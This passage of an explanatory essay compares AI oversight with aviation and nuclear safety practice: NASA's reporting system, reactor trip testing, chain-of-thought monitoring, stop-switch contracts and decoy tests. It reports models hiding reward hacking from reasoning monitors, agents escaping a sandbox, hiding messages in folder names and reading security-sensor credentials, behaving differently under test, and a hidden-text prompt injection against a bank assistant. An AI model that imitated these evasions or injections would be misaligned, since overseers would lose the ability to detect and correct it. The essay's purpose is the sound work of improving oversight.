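Common-cause figures are equally hard to carry over. *Who Audits Whom*, which adapts the model to AI audits, notes that safety engineers usually estimate β with a structured checklist. A checklist built for valves and cables cannot predict whether two language models will misread the same command. Hossain and colleagues expected models from the same family to make more similar errors, but found the opposite on one of their datasets. A company therefore needs to measure shared misses on its own harmful test cases.

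The hardware formulas do fit the parts of an AI oversight system that behave like equipment. Suppose the monitor's server crashes once a month on average. If staff check it once a day, a crash goes unnoticed for an average of 12 hours, or about 1.6% of the time. A heartbeat signal every minute is easy to add and reduces total downtime to about 0.02%, including ten minutes for each restart.

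## Does a measurement stay trustworthy once it is used for enforcement?

Calculations of how well an oversight system works usually assume that the monitor's detection rate stays the same however its alerts are used. That assumption can fail once a bad reading brings a penalty, because the people or systems being watched can avoid the penalty by altering the reading instead of behaving better.

The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in monetary policy in 1975, and *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco) applies it to AI oversight. One of the paper's examples is Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an official emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test ended. The test equipment worked correctly, but its readings did not match the car's emissions on the road.

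Suppose the coding agent cheats in 100 sessions a month and the monitor catches 80 of them. The company then trains the agent to avoid alerts. The next month the agent cheats in 50 sessions and the monitor catches 5. Alerts have fallen by 94% and cheating by half, but undetected cheating has risen from 20 sessions to 45.

### Why NASA collects pilots' reports

Aviation regulators have faced this problem for decades. Many near-accidents leave no useful record unless a pilot or controller describes them, and an honest description may mean admitting they broke a rule. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so pilots have a reason not to report their mistakes to it.

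The FAA set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975, after an airliner crash in Virginia killed 92 people. Pilots' and controllers' organisations refused to support it because they believed the FAA had manipulated or left out data in an earlier study of near-collisions (Eisenbraun, 1980, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*). The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to collect and analyse the reports.

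Anyone can send NASA an aviation safety report. A detachable strip on the form carries the reporter's name so that an analyst can phone for more details. NASA then returns the strip as a receipt, keeps no copy, and deletes anything else that could identify the people involved. It passes urgent hazards to the FAA after removing the identifying information. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

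Under the programme, the FAA may not use a report, or information derived from it, to punish anyone. It also waives some penalties for reporters when it learns of the reported violation from another source.

| Situation | What happens |
|---|---|
| The report describes a crime or an accident | NASA forwards it with the names included, and the FAA may use it |
| Only the report reveals a violation | The FAA can't use it to punish anyone |
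| The FAA has other evidence, and the person reported in time | The FAA may record a violation but waives the fine or suspension if its conditions are met |
| The FAA has other evidence, and the person did not report | The FAA may impose a fine or suspension |

To qualify for the waiver, the person must have broken the rule unintentionally and must normally have sent the report within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, and it excludes anyone the FAA has found to have committed another violation in the previous five years.

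Eisenbraun describes a pilot who flew towards Las Vegas on a moonless night and received permission to descend to 3,500 feet. He asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before controllers told him it was 4,800 feet. NASA already had a similar report and alerted the FAA, which changed the local procedures. To remove the hazard, the FAA needed to know what the controllers had done, but not who the pilot was.

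### What immunity gained and cost

The FAA ran a reporting programme for near-collisions from 1968 to 1971. It withdrew the promise of immunity after about a year, and so few reports then arrived that it abandoned the programme. When NASA's system later began, reports rose about tenfold. Eisenbraun took these accounts mainly from congressional testimony by supporters of immunity.

The figures don't isolate the effect of immunity, either. The FAA's own 1975 programme had also offered a waiver, with little result. The support of pilots' organisations probably mattered too, as did NASA's involvement, because a promise not to punish people is more credible when the organisation that receives their reports has no power to punish them.

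Immunity also made enforcement harder. In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to end the waiver. He said that in 1976 and 1977 the agency had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, but immunity had prevented another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have broken a rule.

John Burton, the congressman whose committee oversaw the FAA, replied that the agency had caused much of the damage itself. In about 28% of the blocked cases, the FAA had not asked NASA within the 45-day limit whether a report existed. The two sides compromised by limiting the waiver to people who filed a report themselves, where it had previously protected everyone involved in a reported incident. The FAA could also finish its investigation and record a violation, which would count against the person next time.

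This was a sensible compromise because it limited abuse without letting the FAA see the reports. But the waiver affects what people report. The pilots' association AOPA says in *NASA ASRS Reports* that pilots often file reports to qualify for the waiver. More reports from one airport could therefore mean that the airport has become more dangerous or that pilots there expect more inspections. The reports are useful for finding hazards but poor for estimating how common those hazards are.

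### Protection for flight data

Airlines also study routine recordings from their aircraft to find problems such as descending too fast before landing. Although pilots can't choose which flights are recorded, an airline can choose not to analyze the recordings. Airlines and pilots' associations said they would stop taking part unless the government wrote protection from enforcement into its regulations, according to the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001).

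The resulting rule bars the FAA from using data from an approved programme against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In return, the airline must follow an FAA-approved plan, send the FAA combined statistics from many flights and report how it has corrected problems. If the airline fails to correct a serious problem, the FAA can withdraw approval, and data collected after that are not protected. The FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) also keeps information the agency receives from these programmes confidential.

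The protection prevents outsiders from checking the data and lets some accidental violations go unpunished. But without it, airlines might not collect the data at all, and the FAA would know less about where the next accident could happen.

### Penalising a model for its reasoning

An AI model doesn't decide whether to file a report, but training can change its chain of thought in a similar way. In reinforcement learning, software gives each attempt at a task a score, called the reward, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. If the developer adds a penalty for suspicious reasoning, the reward becomes:

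reward = task score − λ × suspicion score

Here λ sets the size of the penalty. A model can lower its suspicion score by cheating less, or by cheating just as often and writing less about it. Training can favour either, because both reduce the penalty in the same way.

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2025. They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks that it could appear to solve by cheating, known as reward hacking, such as by interfering with the tests instead of writing a working program. A second language model monitored the first model's chain of thought for signs of reward hacking, and the researchers then included the monitor's judgement in the reward.

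*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) summarises results showing that the penalty could improve performance and suppress some of the cheating, but could also produce a model that kept cheating but left it out of its reasoning. Baker and colleagues found the benefit with little training pressure and the hidden cheating with too much. A developer who stopped checking after the early improvement could miss the later hidden cheating.

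The roadmap suggests that the form of concealment depends on the monitor. A model penalised for discussing certain topics might discuss them in other words, while one penalised for anything suspicious might use steganography, hiding messages in innocent-looking text. The roadmap presents these as possibilities rather than findings.

### Unreadable reasoning without a penalty

Several later studies also found that training against a monitor can make reasoning less informative. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) show that monitors can fail even when nobody scores the reasoning. They trained three openly available models on three tasks with rewards that contradicted the instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the model was rewarded only for exceeding it. In another, the model was supposed to judge two equally good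 answers fairly but received a higher reward for preferring the one from Google's Gemini. The third rewarded programs that passed some tests and failed others. For comparison, they also trained copies with rewards that matched the instructions.

| | Trained with the correct reward | Trained with the wrong reward |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that pursued the wrong goal | 5% | 87% |
| Share of those outputs that the monitor flagged | Not reported | 18% |

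In the word-limit task, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote answers up to three times too long. The researchers reduced the problem by having a language model infer from past attempts what the reward seemed to favour, then adding that description to the prompt during training. The models began to mention the real goal in their reasoning. Monitorability, or how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the chain of thought, rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

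These tasks are unusually hard for a monitor that, like this one, reads only the instructions and the reasoning. A model can write too many words without a plan, and a program that counted the words would catch every case. Breaking into a company's network takes many steps, and the model would probably have to reason about more of them. The experiment therefore supports monitoring reasoning and actions together more than it supports giving up on monitoring reasoning.

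OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning at the scale the company was then using did not appear to reduce monitorability much. But on some tasks that needed little reasoning, the chains of thought became shorter during training and monitorability fell. These findings are consistent with Yan and Hewitt's results, because average monitorability across many tasks can stay steady while a monitor becomes less useful on a few.

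OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* gives another reason for optimism. If a model has difficulty changing its reasoning on purpose, it will also have difficulty deceiving a monitor. This is less reassuring about training, because training can change what a model writes without the model controlling it.

Gasser and colleagues say that every measure loses its value under enough pressure to score well on it. The evidence on chains of thought doesn't show that this is inevitable, but their advice to recheck measures regularly and give each one an expiry date is useful either way.

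### When graders saw the chain of thought

These findings explain why OpenAI tries to keep the chain of thought away from graders, the language models that help score attempts during training. A grader that reads the reasoning may give a lower score when the reasoning looks bad, which would have the same effect as the penalty in the formula, even if nobody intended it. *Monitoring Monitorability*, which reported OpenAI's 2025 results, lists such accidental pressure among the reasons monitorability may decline.

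Both OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed lapses in which graders had access to the chain of thought during training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that such a grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking. At Anthropic, the error affected 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI found its lapses after building software to search past training runs for them.

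OpenAI concluded that the error had probably done little harm. The graders' access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores, and monitorability stayed fairly steady during the affected training. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed and said this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the disclosure would otherwise have caused.

Rare statements remain a concern. Suppose a model mentioned wanting power in 1 of every 1,000 affected attempts, and the grader lowered the score only for those. Since 1.5% of all attempts were affected, the penalized ones would be 15 in a million. That is too few to shift the average scores, but a very large training run might contain enough of them to teach the model to stop mentioning it. Redwood's reviewer put the chance of such suppression at about 3%. If it happened, researchers would lose evidence of a dangerous goal, and later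 models trained on this one's outputs might inherit the problem.

OpenAI has since released data and code for its monitorability tests and added results to older models' published safety documents. Other companies can use the tests to check whether chains of thought are still informative after training. But the tests could miss a change as rare as the one in Redwood's example, and they would lose much of their value if a company adjusted its training until the scores looked good.

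### Stopping a run or training on the reading

The risk that a reading becomes untrustworthy depends on how a company uses it. Stopping a run in response to an alert doesn't itself change the model. In September, OpenAI's monitor detected that an agent had escaped to the live internet, and the company abandoned the run. Abandoning it didn't reward the model for reasoning in ways that are harder to monitor.

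| What the company does with an alert | What changes | Danger to later readings |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the run | The run ends | Low |
| Repairs a test that rewarded cheating | Later training no longer rewards that method | Low |
| Leaves flagged sessions out of the next model's training data | The next model learns from sessions the monitor passed, including its misses | Moderate |
| Keeps the trained version with the fewest alerts | That version may misbehave less or be harder to monitor | Grows with the number of versions |
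| Subtracts the suspicion score from the reward | Training favours low scores throughout | High |

The last column is a judgement based on how directly the reading affects the model, since nobody has measured all five uses side by side. Choosing the one of eight trained versions that sets off the monitor least is mild pressure, equivalent to three yes-or-no decisions, while a penalty in the reward can influence millions of attempts.

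Stopping a run doesn't completely avoid this problem. An agent that receives a refusal can rephrase its request later in the same session, and the company may use the transcript to train another model. To keep the monitor useful, the company has to track where the alerts and transcripts go after the run ends.

The second use in the table resembles the FAA's response at Las Vegas. If the monitor finds that an agent passes tests by deleting them, engineers can protect the tests and leave the reasoning alone. This takes more work than adding a penalty, because someone has to find the cause of each kind of cheating. A company could also penalise the deletion itself. That puts no direct pressure on the reasoning, but Yan and Hewitt's results suggest the reasoning may still become less informative if the check on actions is flawed.

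### Separating investigators from regulators

The same problem affects organisations. A company that must pause an expensive training run after a bad reading has a reason to interpret the reading generously. A second team helps less if both teams answer to the same manager.

| Job | US aviation | US nuclear power before 1975 | A company testing its own AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect warnings | NASA and the airlines | Plant owners and the Atomic Energy Commission | The company |
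| Investigate failures | NTSB | Atomic Energy Commission | The company, sometimes with invited outsiders |
| Order changes | FAA | Atomic Energy Commission | The company |

The NTSB investigates accidents and makes recommendations, while the FAA writes and enforces the rules. The board was attached to the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, until it became fully independent in 1975. An investigator may conclude that a bad rule or a careless inspection contributed to a crash, and that conclusion is harder to write if the agency responsible also supervises the investigation.

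The Atomic Energy Commission had a different conflict of interest, because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress passed a law in 1974 to abolish it. In January 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation, and a separate agency took over energy research and development. Splitting the two roles removed the conflict but did not guarantee good oversight, and the accident at Three Mile Island happened four years later.

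AI companies that both develop models and judge their safety resemble the old commission. The comparison is limited because a company may have commercial reasons to avoid a disaster, and a government can add a regulator without breaking up the company. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She argues that comparisons can be valuable even between dissimilar fields, partly because they show which policies are unlikely to transfer.

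### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

According to *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of employees. OpenAI also supported a provision in the proposed US FRONTIER Act that would make independent verification mandatory.

Access matters because an evaluator who relies on a company's summary can't tell whether the monitor covered everything or whether a grader saw the chain of thought. Ansari (*Beyond Training*, 2026) assessed 20 mechanisms for governing AI models in use and found that the commercial technology needed for 15 of them already exists. But that readiness depends on cooperation from the company that runs the model.

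According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR says investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Searching the training data would help them find out whether training had rewarded the behaviour, which a transcript of the incident alone can't establish.

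METR and Redwood found monitoring weaknesses in their pilot review, which shows what outside access can achieve. But the review took place earlier in the year, so it isn't evidence that either company has kept its September promise. A company could show that it has by publishing the evaluators' names, their starting date, the systems they can examine and the people who receive their findings.

Evaluators who depend on an invitation are also less independent than the NTSB. Singh reports that concern about future invitations influenced some of METR's drafting and redaction decisions in its Hugging Face investigation, though METR stands by its conclusions. The agreed scope left out the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. A legal right of access would reduce this pressure, as long as the company couldn't choose the evaluator or narrow the questions.

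### Do evaluators who can only report protect anyone?

A critic could object that an evaluator without the power to stop a dangerous run protects nobody. On 27 June, OpenAI's own staff had a correct alert and still let the run continue, which supports this objection.

But investigators can prevent harm without giving orders. Germany's BFU could only recommend that pilots follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller's instructions, and ICAO's procedures now require it. In the United States, the Department of Transportation must give a formal written reply within 90 days to each NTSB recommendation addressed to it. It can refuse, but the public can usually read both the recommendation and the reply.

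An AI company could adopt a faster version of this rule. Evaluators would send serious findings to a named person with the authority to stop the run, and the run would pause if that person did not answer within an hour. Singh proposes that OpenAI's safety team be able to withhold approval for a restart and that the company record why whenever it decides to resume. If the company rejected a finding, the evaluators would also need permission to tell a regulator or the public.

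Giving evaluators a stop switch would be quicker, but staff might then tell them less, as pilots told the FAA less. Evaluators would also be judging the results of their own decisions. It is usually better to keep evaluation separate from the power to stop the system and require the company to respond, except in emergencies, when waiting an hour could be too long. Neither arrangement is fast enough to replace automatic checks before an action, but evaluators can test whether those checks work.

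The FAA's exceptions could be a model for treating companies that disclose their mistakes. A regulator could waive the fine when a company promptly reports that it accidentally exposed the chain of thought to a grader, and still punish a company that did so deliberately or concealed the exposure. The company would remain liable for any harm that followed, but it would lose less by reporting the error than by hiding it.

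## How can a hand-over be specified and tested?

An outside evaluator can check a hand-over only if someone has written down how it should work. Software engineers call such a document an interface contract. It specifies what the sending component must provide, what the receiving component can rely on, and what happens when either one fails. For example, if the coding agent's alert rule relies on recent scores, the contract needs to set a maximum age for the scores the monitor sends and specify what the rule does when a score arrives late.

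### A contract for the coding agent

The contract below covers the path from the monitor to the stop switch, with invented limits.

| Item | Sender guarantees | Receiver may assume | If this fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score scale | The monitor sends the highest score of any call, from 0 to 100 | A higher score means more suspicious behaviour, but isn't a probability | The rule treats any other value as missing |
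| Monitor version | The monitor adds its version number to each score | The threshold of 80 suits that version | The rule treats scores from unknown versions as missing |
| Maximum age | Each score reaches the rule within 10 seconds of the call | The score describes what the agent is doing now | The rule treats older scores as missing |
| Missing readings | The monitor sends "no score" when it can't judge a call | Silence means a fault, not a quiet session | Software freezes the agent and alerts the reviewer |
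| Who decides | The rule alerts the on-call reviewer within 10 seconds | The reviewer may stop the session without asking anyone | The rule alerts a backup reviewer |
| No answer | The reviewer decides within 5 minutes | The agent may continue until then | Software freezes the agent until a person releases it |
| Stop | The switch ends the session and cancels access within 35 seconds, then confirms both | The session is over only after the confirmation | The reviewer calls engineers who can disconnect the server |

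If every part takes all the time it is allowed, the agent stops 5 minutes and 55 seconds after the suspicious call. In the original example, the reviewer opened the alert after seven minutes, so under this contract the agent would already have stopped. The company can also use the contract to identify in advance which calls can do harm in less than six minutes, and decide to check those before they run.

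Contracts often leave out the hand-over to a person. *The Missing Layer* (Kumar and Jha, 2026) gives a sample specification for an agent that advises on drug doses. It names the committee responsible, requires two people to sign off changes, and blocks any dose that conflicts with a patient's allergies or other medicines. The software then puts the case in a high-severity queue, but the specification doesn't assign anyone to read the queue or set a deadline for reading it. The paper's sample for a travel-booking agent deals better with a person who doesn't respond. The agent can't make a large payment unless the user confirms it within 60 seconds.

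### Four ways a stop can go wrong

A company can look for missing terms with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis that Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and map who or what controls each part of the system. They then ask how each control action could cause harm. An action can be missing, taken when it would do harm, mistimed, stopped too soon, or applied too long. Finally, analysts look for what could cause each of these problems.

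| Problem | Example with the stop switch | Possible cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The agent copies the database and nobody stops it | The reviewer assumes that software has already frozen the agent | The alert shows whether the agent is still running |
| Harmful | The stop leaves a database half moved | The alert shows the score but not the agent's current task | The switch offers a stop at the next safe point |
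| Mistimed | The session ends before the software saves its record, so nobody can tell what the agent did | The switch deletes the session's temporary files | The software saves the record continuously |
| Stopped too soon | The agent regains access and resumes copying | The freeze lowered its score | Only a person can restore access |
| Applied too long | The nightly backup fails because it used the agent's cancelled login | Nobody is responsible for reviewing old stops | A named person reviews each stop the same day |

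A reliability figure for the switch would reveal none of these problems, because in each case the equipment does what its designers intended.

Researchers have applied STPA to AI systems, though mostly in desk studies. Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues (2023) used it to find hazards in the development and use of image generators. Simon Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied it to a published argument that a hypothetical AI company's agent would not leak sensitive data. Mylius found that STPA could identify causes that less structured methods may miss. Neither study tested whether companies that use STPA have fewer incidents.

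### Why reactor tests overlap

Reactor staff test the path in sections because they can't raise the pressure to a dangerous level to see whether the rods drop. One test feeds in a false pressure signal to check the bistable. Others check that the logic responds to the bistables and that the breaker opens when the logic sends a trip signal.

Each test has to include the point where the previous one ended. If one stopped at the bistable's output and the next began at the relay's input, both could pass even if the wire between them led to the wrong relay. In 1996 the NRC asked plants to compare their circuit drawings with their test procedures, because some plants had found parts of the safety logic that no test covered. The last test also has to reach the moving parts of the breaker, where Salem's trip failed.

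The coding agent's path can be divided in the same way.

| Test | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A test agent opens a decoy password file | The alert rule receives the score |
| Delivery | An engineer makes the monitor send a score of 86 | The reviewer opens the alert |
| Stopping | The reviewer opens a test alert and presses the switch | The agent's programs have ended and the servers reject its login |

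The first two tests both cover the link between the monitor and the rule, and the last two both cover the alert on the reviewer's phone. If the delivery test began with a message typed by hand, nobody would have tested whether the rule sends a message.

### Timing a planted event from start to finish

Testing the path in sections shows which link has failed, but not how long the whole path takes on a busy night. To measure that, the company can stage a harmless event in which a scripted agent opens a decoy file at a random time. The passwords in the file don't work. Software with synchronised clocks records what follows, as in this invented example.

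| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| The agent opens the decoy file | 02:14:00 |
| The alert rule receives the score | 02:14:08 |
| The alert reaches the reviewer's phone | 02:14:15 |
| The reviewer opens it | 02:21:15 |
| The reviewer presses the stop switch | 02:24:15 |
| The screen shows "session stopped" | 02:24:16 |
| The agent's last program ends | 02:25:05 |

The total is 11 minutes and 5 seconds. The test reveals three faults. Software should have frozen the agent at 02:19:15, when the reviewer's five minutes ran out, but it did not. The switch took 50 seconds instead of 35, and the screen showed the agent as stopped 49 seconds before it was.

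Passing a few tests is weak evidence of reliability. If a company ran one test a week for a year and all 52 succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 tests without a failure. Software can run 300 tests of the automatic links in a day, but testing the reviewers with 300 night-time alerts would exhaust them.

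### Drills for people, and new tests after updates

Because tests of people are expensive, each should cover something that automatic tests can't. In one drill, the first reviewer doesn't answer. In another, the automatic shutdown fails, as it did at OpenAI on 20 September. In a third, staff could get the facts that OpenAI's responders had on 27 June, without the outcome, and say whether they would stop the run.

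Airport security has long used planted events of this kind. Software adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and afterwards notifies the screener that it was a test. This measures how much screeners miss and gives them practice with something they rarely see. At an AI company, a reviewer used to such tests may dismiss a real alert as another one. Staff should give every alert the full response, and the organisers should reveal a test only after the agent has stopped.

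OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, recommended safety drills at least once a year. With only one drill a year, most people on an on-call rota would never be on shift for one.

A test result also becomes outdated when the system changes. Aviation has a standard for this, DO-330, which covers software tools used in certifying aircraft software. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes how it treats a tool that engineers want to reuse:

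- If nothing has changed, the tool's approval stands.
- If only its surroundings have changed, the applicant has to show that they are equivalent to the old ones.
- If the tool has changed, the applicant has to qualify it again, but only for what the change could affect.

Under a similar rule, a company that updated its monitor would repeat the detection test and run the monitor on its stored sessions. If it updated the agent instead, the monitor's operating conditions would have changed, and the approval would lapse unless the company showed that the monitor could still detect misbehaviour by the new agent. This is a sensible default for AI monitors, but it would be expensive for a company that updates its agents every few weeks.

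### Safety cases before training

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI committed to some of this testing. It said it was adding automated probers, which regularly test whether its controls work, and tripwires, which are decoys meant to expose an intruder.

OpenAI also tests one of the hand-overs within its monitoring system. It sends a random 5% of the activity that the first layer clears to further review, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. If the first layer wrongly cleared 200 harmful actions, the sample would contain about 10 of them, and OpenAI could multiply the number it found by 20 to estimate the total. But the estimate would not count harmful actions that the later review also missed.

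Frontier training runs skip the first layer. A reviewing model checks the agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. If a turn lasts two hours, the reading could be almost two hours old before anyone's 30-minute limit begins. OpenAI is moving to checks at least every 30 minutes, which would limit how old these readings can be.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to justify a training run before starting or continuing it. It calls for structured safety documentation, and ideally a full safety case, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI extends the idea to training,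 but calls it an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the review process in OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training. A colleague who didn't write the safety case looks for weaknesses in it and writes a "dissent report", which the training team has to answer. The reviewers include a research head, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, a plan to pause every affected run takes effect.

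The dissent report may be the most useful part of the proposal. OpenAI's safety case for the run of 20 September left out how quickly anyone would stop the run. A colleague working through the four STPA questions would have had to ask what happens if the stop comes late. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company.

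By November OpenAI had put part of this into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that Control Room, the company's system for stopping research jobs, requires each job in which a model acts as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case. The job also needs an ID, which the software running the model checks before producing any output. A monitor can order a stop by sending that ID to Control Room.

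If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests. At launch this default applied only to research on frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report. The company also checks constantly for models running outside the system, which is necessary because Control Room can't stop a job that never sends it a request. A link to a safety case shows only that an approved case exists, so someone still has to check that it covers what the job does.

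### Which results are public

OpenAI has published a few timings for separate parts of the path from monitoring to enforcement. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox.

Control Room's 35-second limit covers only the final step, and OpenAI has released no independent test results or false-alarm figures for it, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. The research program may keep running after the stop, although it can't get more output from the model, so a command the agent had already started might finish. A test of Control Room should therefore continue until the agent's last program ends.

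### Does AI oversight lack a specification layer?

Kumar and Jha argue that every team writes its own rules, logs and escalation paths because the field has no shared way to specify what an agent may do. They divide oversight into five layers: making behaviour visible, specifying limits, enforcing them, evaluating the system and escalating problems. They find none of the four signs they look for that specification has become a mature discipline: a shared vocabulary, design principles, standards for combining different teams' specifications, and practices such as version control and sign-off.

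Recent proposals for common safety standards support part of this diagnosis. OpenAI suggests that companies should have to prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross a capability limit. It would base these limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies, so the same limit could correspond to different levels of capability at each one.

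There is little evidence for the wider claim. Kumar and Jha leave a structured survey for a later paper, and they haven't yet validated their prototype. "None" is also too strong, since they praise Cedar, a language for access rules, for its precise meaning and its version control.

The rule in Kumar and Jha's main example is harder to specify than they suggest. In the example, a news story contains hidden text that leads a bank's assistant to recommend a money transfer in a draft email, and a busy manager sends the email. Kumar and Jha say this would have been prevented by a two-line rule that news may inform a summary but may not produce recommendations to act. Software can track which text came from the news feed, as FORGE does. But deciding whether a sentence recommends an action means judging its meaning, so the rule would still depend on a model that makes mistakes.

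OpenAI's incidents only partly support the argument. On 27 June, a written list of behaviours that require escalation could have changed the decision. On 20 September, OpenAI already expected an automatic shutdown, which failed. A test might have found the fault, but a better specification would not have fixed it.

### The comparison with aviation certification

Zietsman makes a related argument from DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software. For the most critical software, engineers must trace requirements to code in both directions, and code without a requirement counts as a fault even if it works. Engineers following such a rule would probably have flagged the alignment function that Ariane 5 inherited and didn't need.

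Because this tracing doesn't work for neural networks, Zietsman proposes applying the standard's principles to the documents that govern an AI system, such as its written instructions. In a sample of 34 such documents, none stated when it would expire or need review, and 32 fell below the pass mark for overall quality. Zietsman designed the scoring scheme, AI models did the scoring, and no data link low scores to failures. The finding about expiry is more convincing than the overall scores because it is easy to check whether a document contains a review date.

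Zietsman also concedes that a complete document can't force a model to behave. For hand-overs, though, the comparison with aviation is stronger than Zietsman claims. The alert rule, the message service and the stop switch are ordinary software, so a company could trace each function to a contract term and a test. Only the monitor and the reviewer would need statistical evidence.

### Behaviour that nobody foresaw

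A planted event tests only behaviour that someone thought of. A company could pass 300 tests with decoy password files without learning whether its monitor would notice agents hiding messages in folder names, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

Tests of the later steps carry over better to unfamiliar events, because an alert travels the same way whatever caused it. But a reviewer recognises a stolen password at once and may need an hour to understand something new, so timings from familiar events will tend to be too short.

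Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In its September proposal, OpenAI asks developers to track this and set limits that would block a run. A scripted test agent avoids this problem but doesn't reproduce how a real agent would respond to being stopped.

Unexpected behaviour can damage the oversight system too. In July, agents read the credentials for the security tool's sensors. A test passed the week before would not have shown whether those sensors still worked. Running automatic tests during the riskiest jobs, from computers the agents can't reach, would reduce this gap.

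Zietsman suggests writing down the assumptions behind a document and treating it as expired when one of them fails. This helps when someone notices the failure. The contract's defaults go further, because software can freeze an agent when a score is missing, even if nobody predicted why it would be missing. But neither protects the company if the monitor is working normally and gives a new kind of attack a score of 12.
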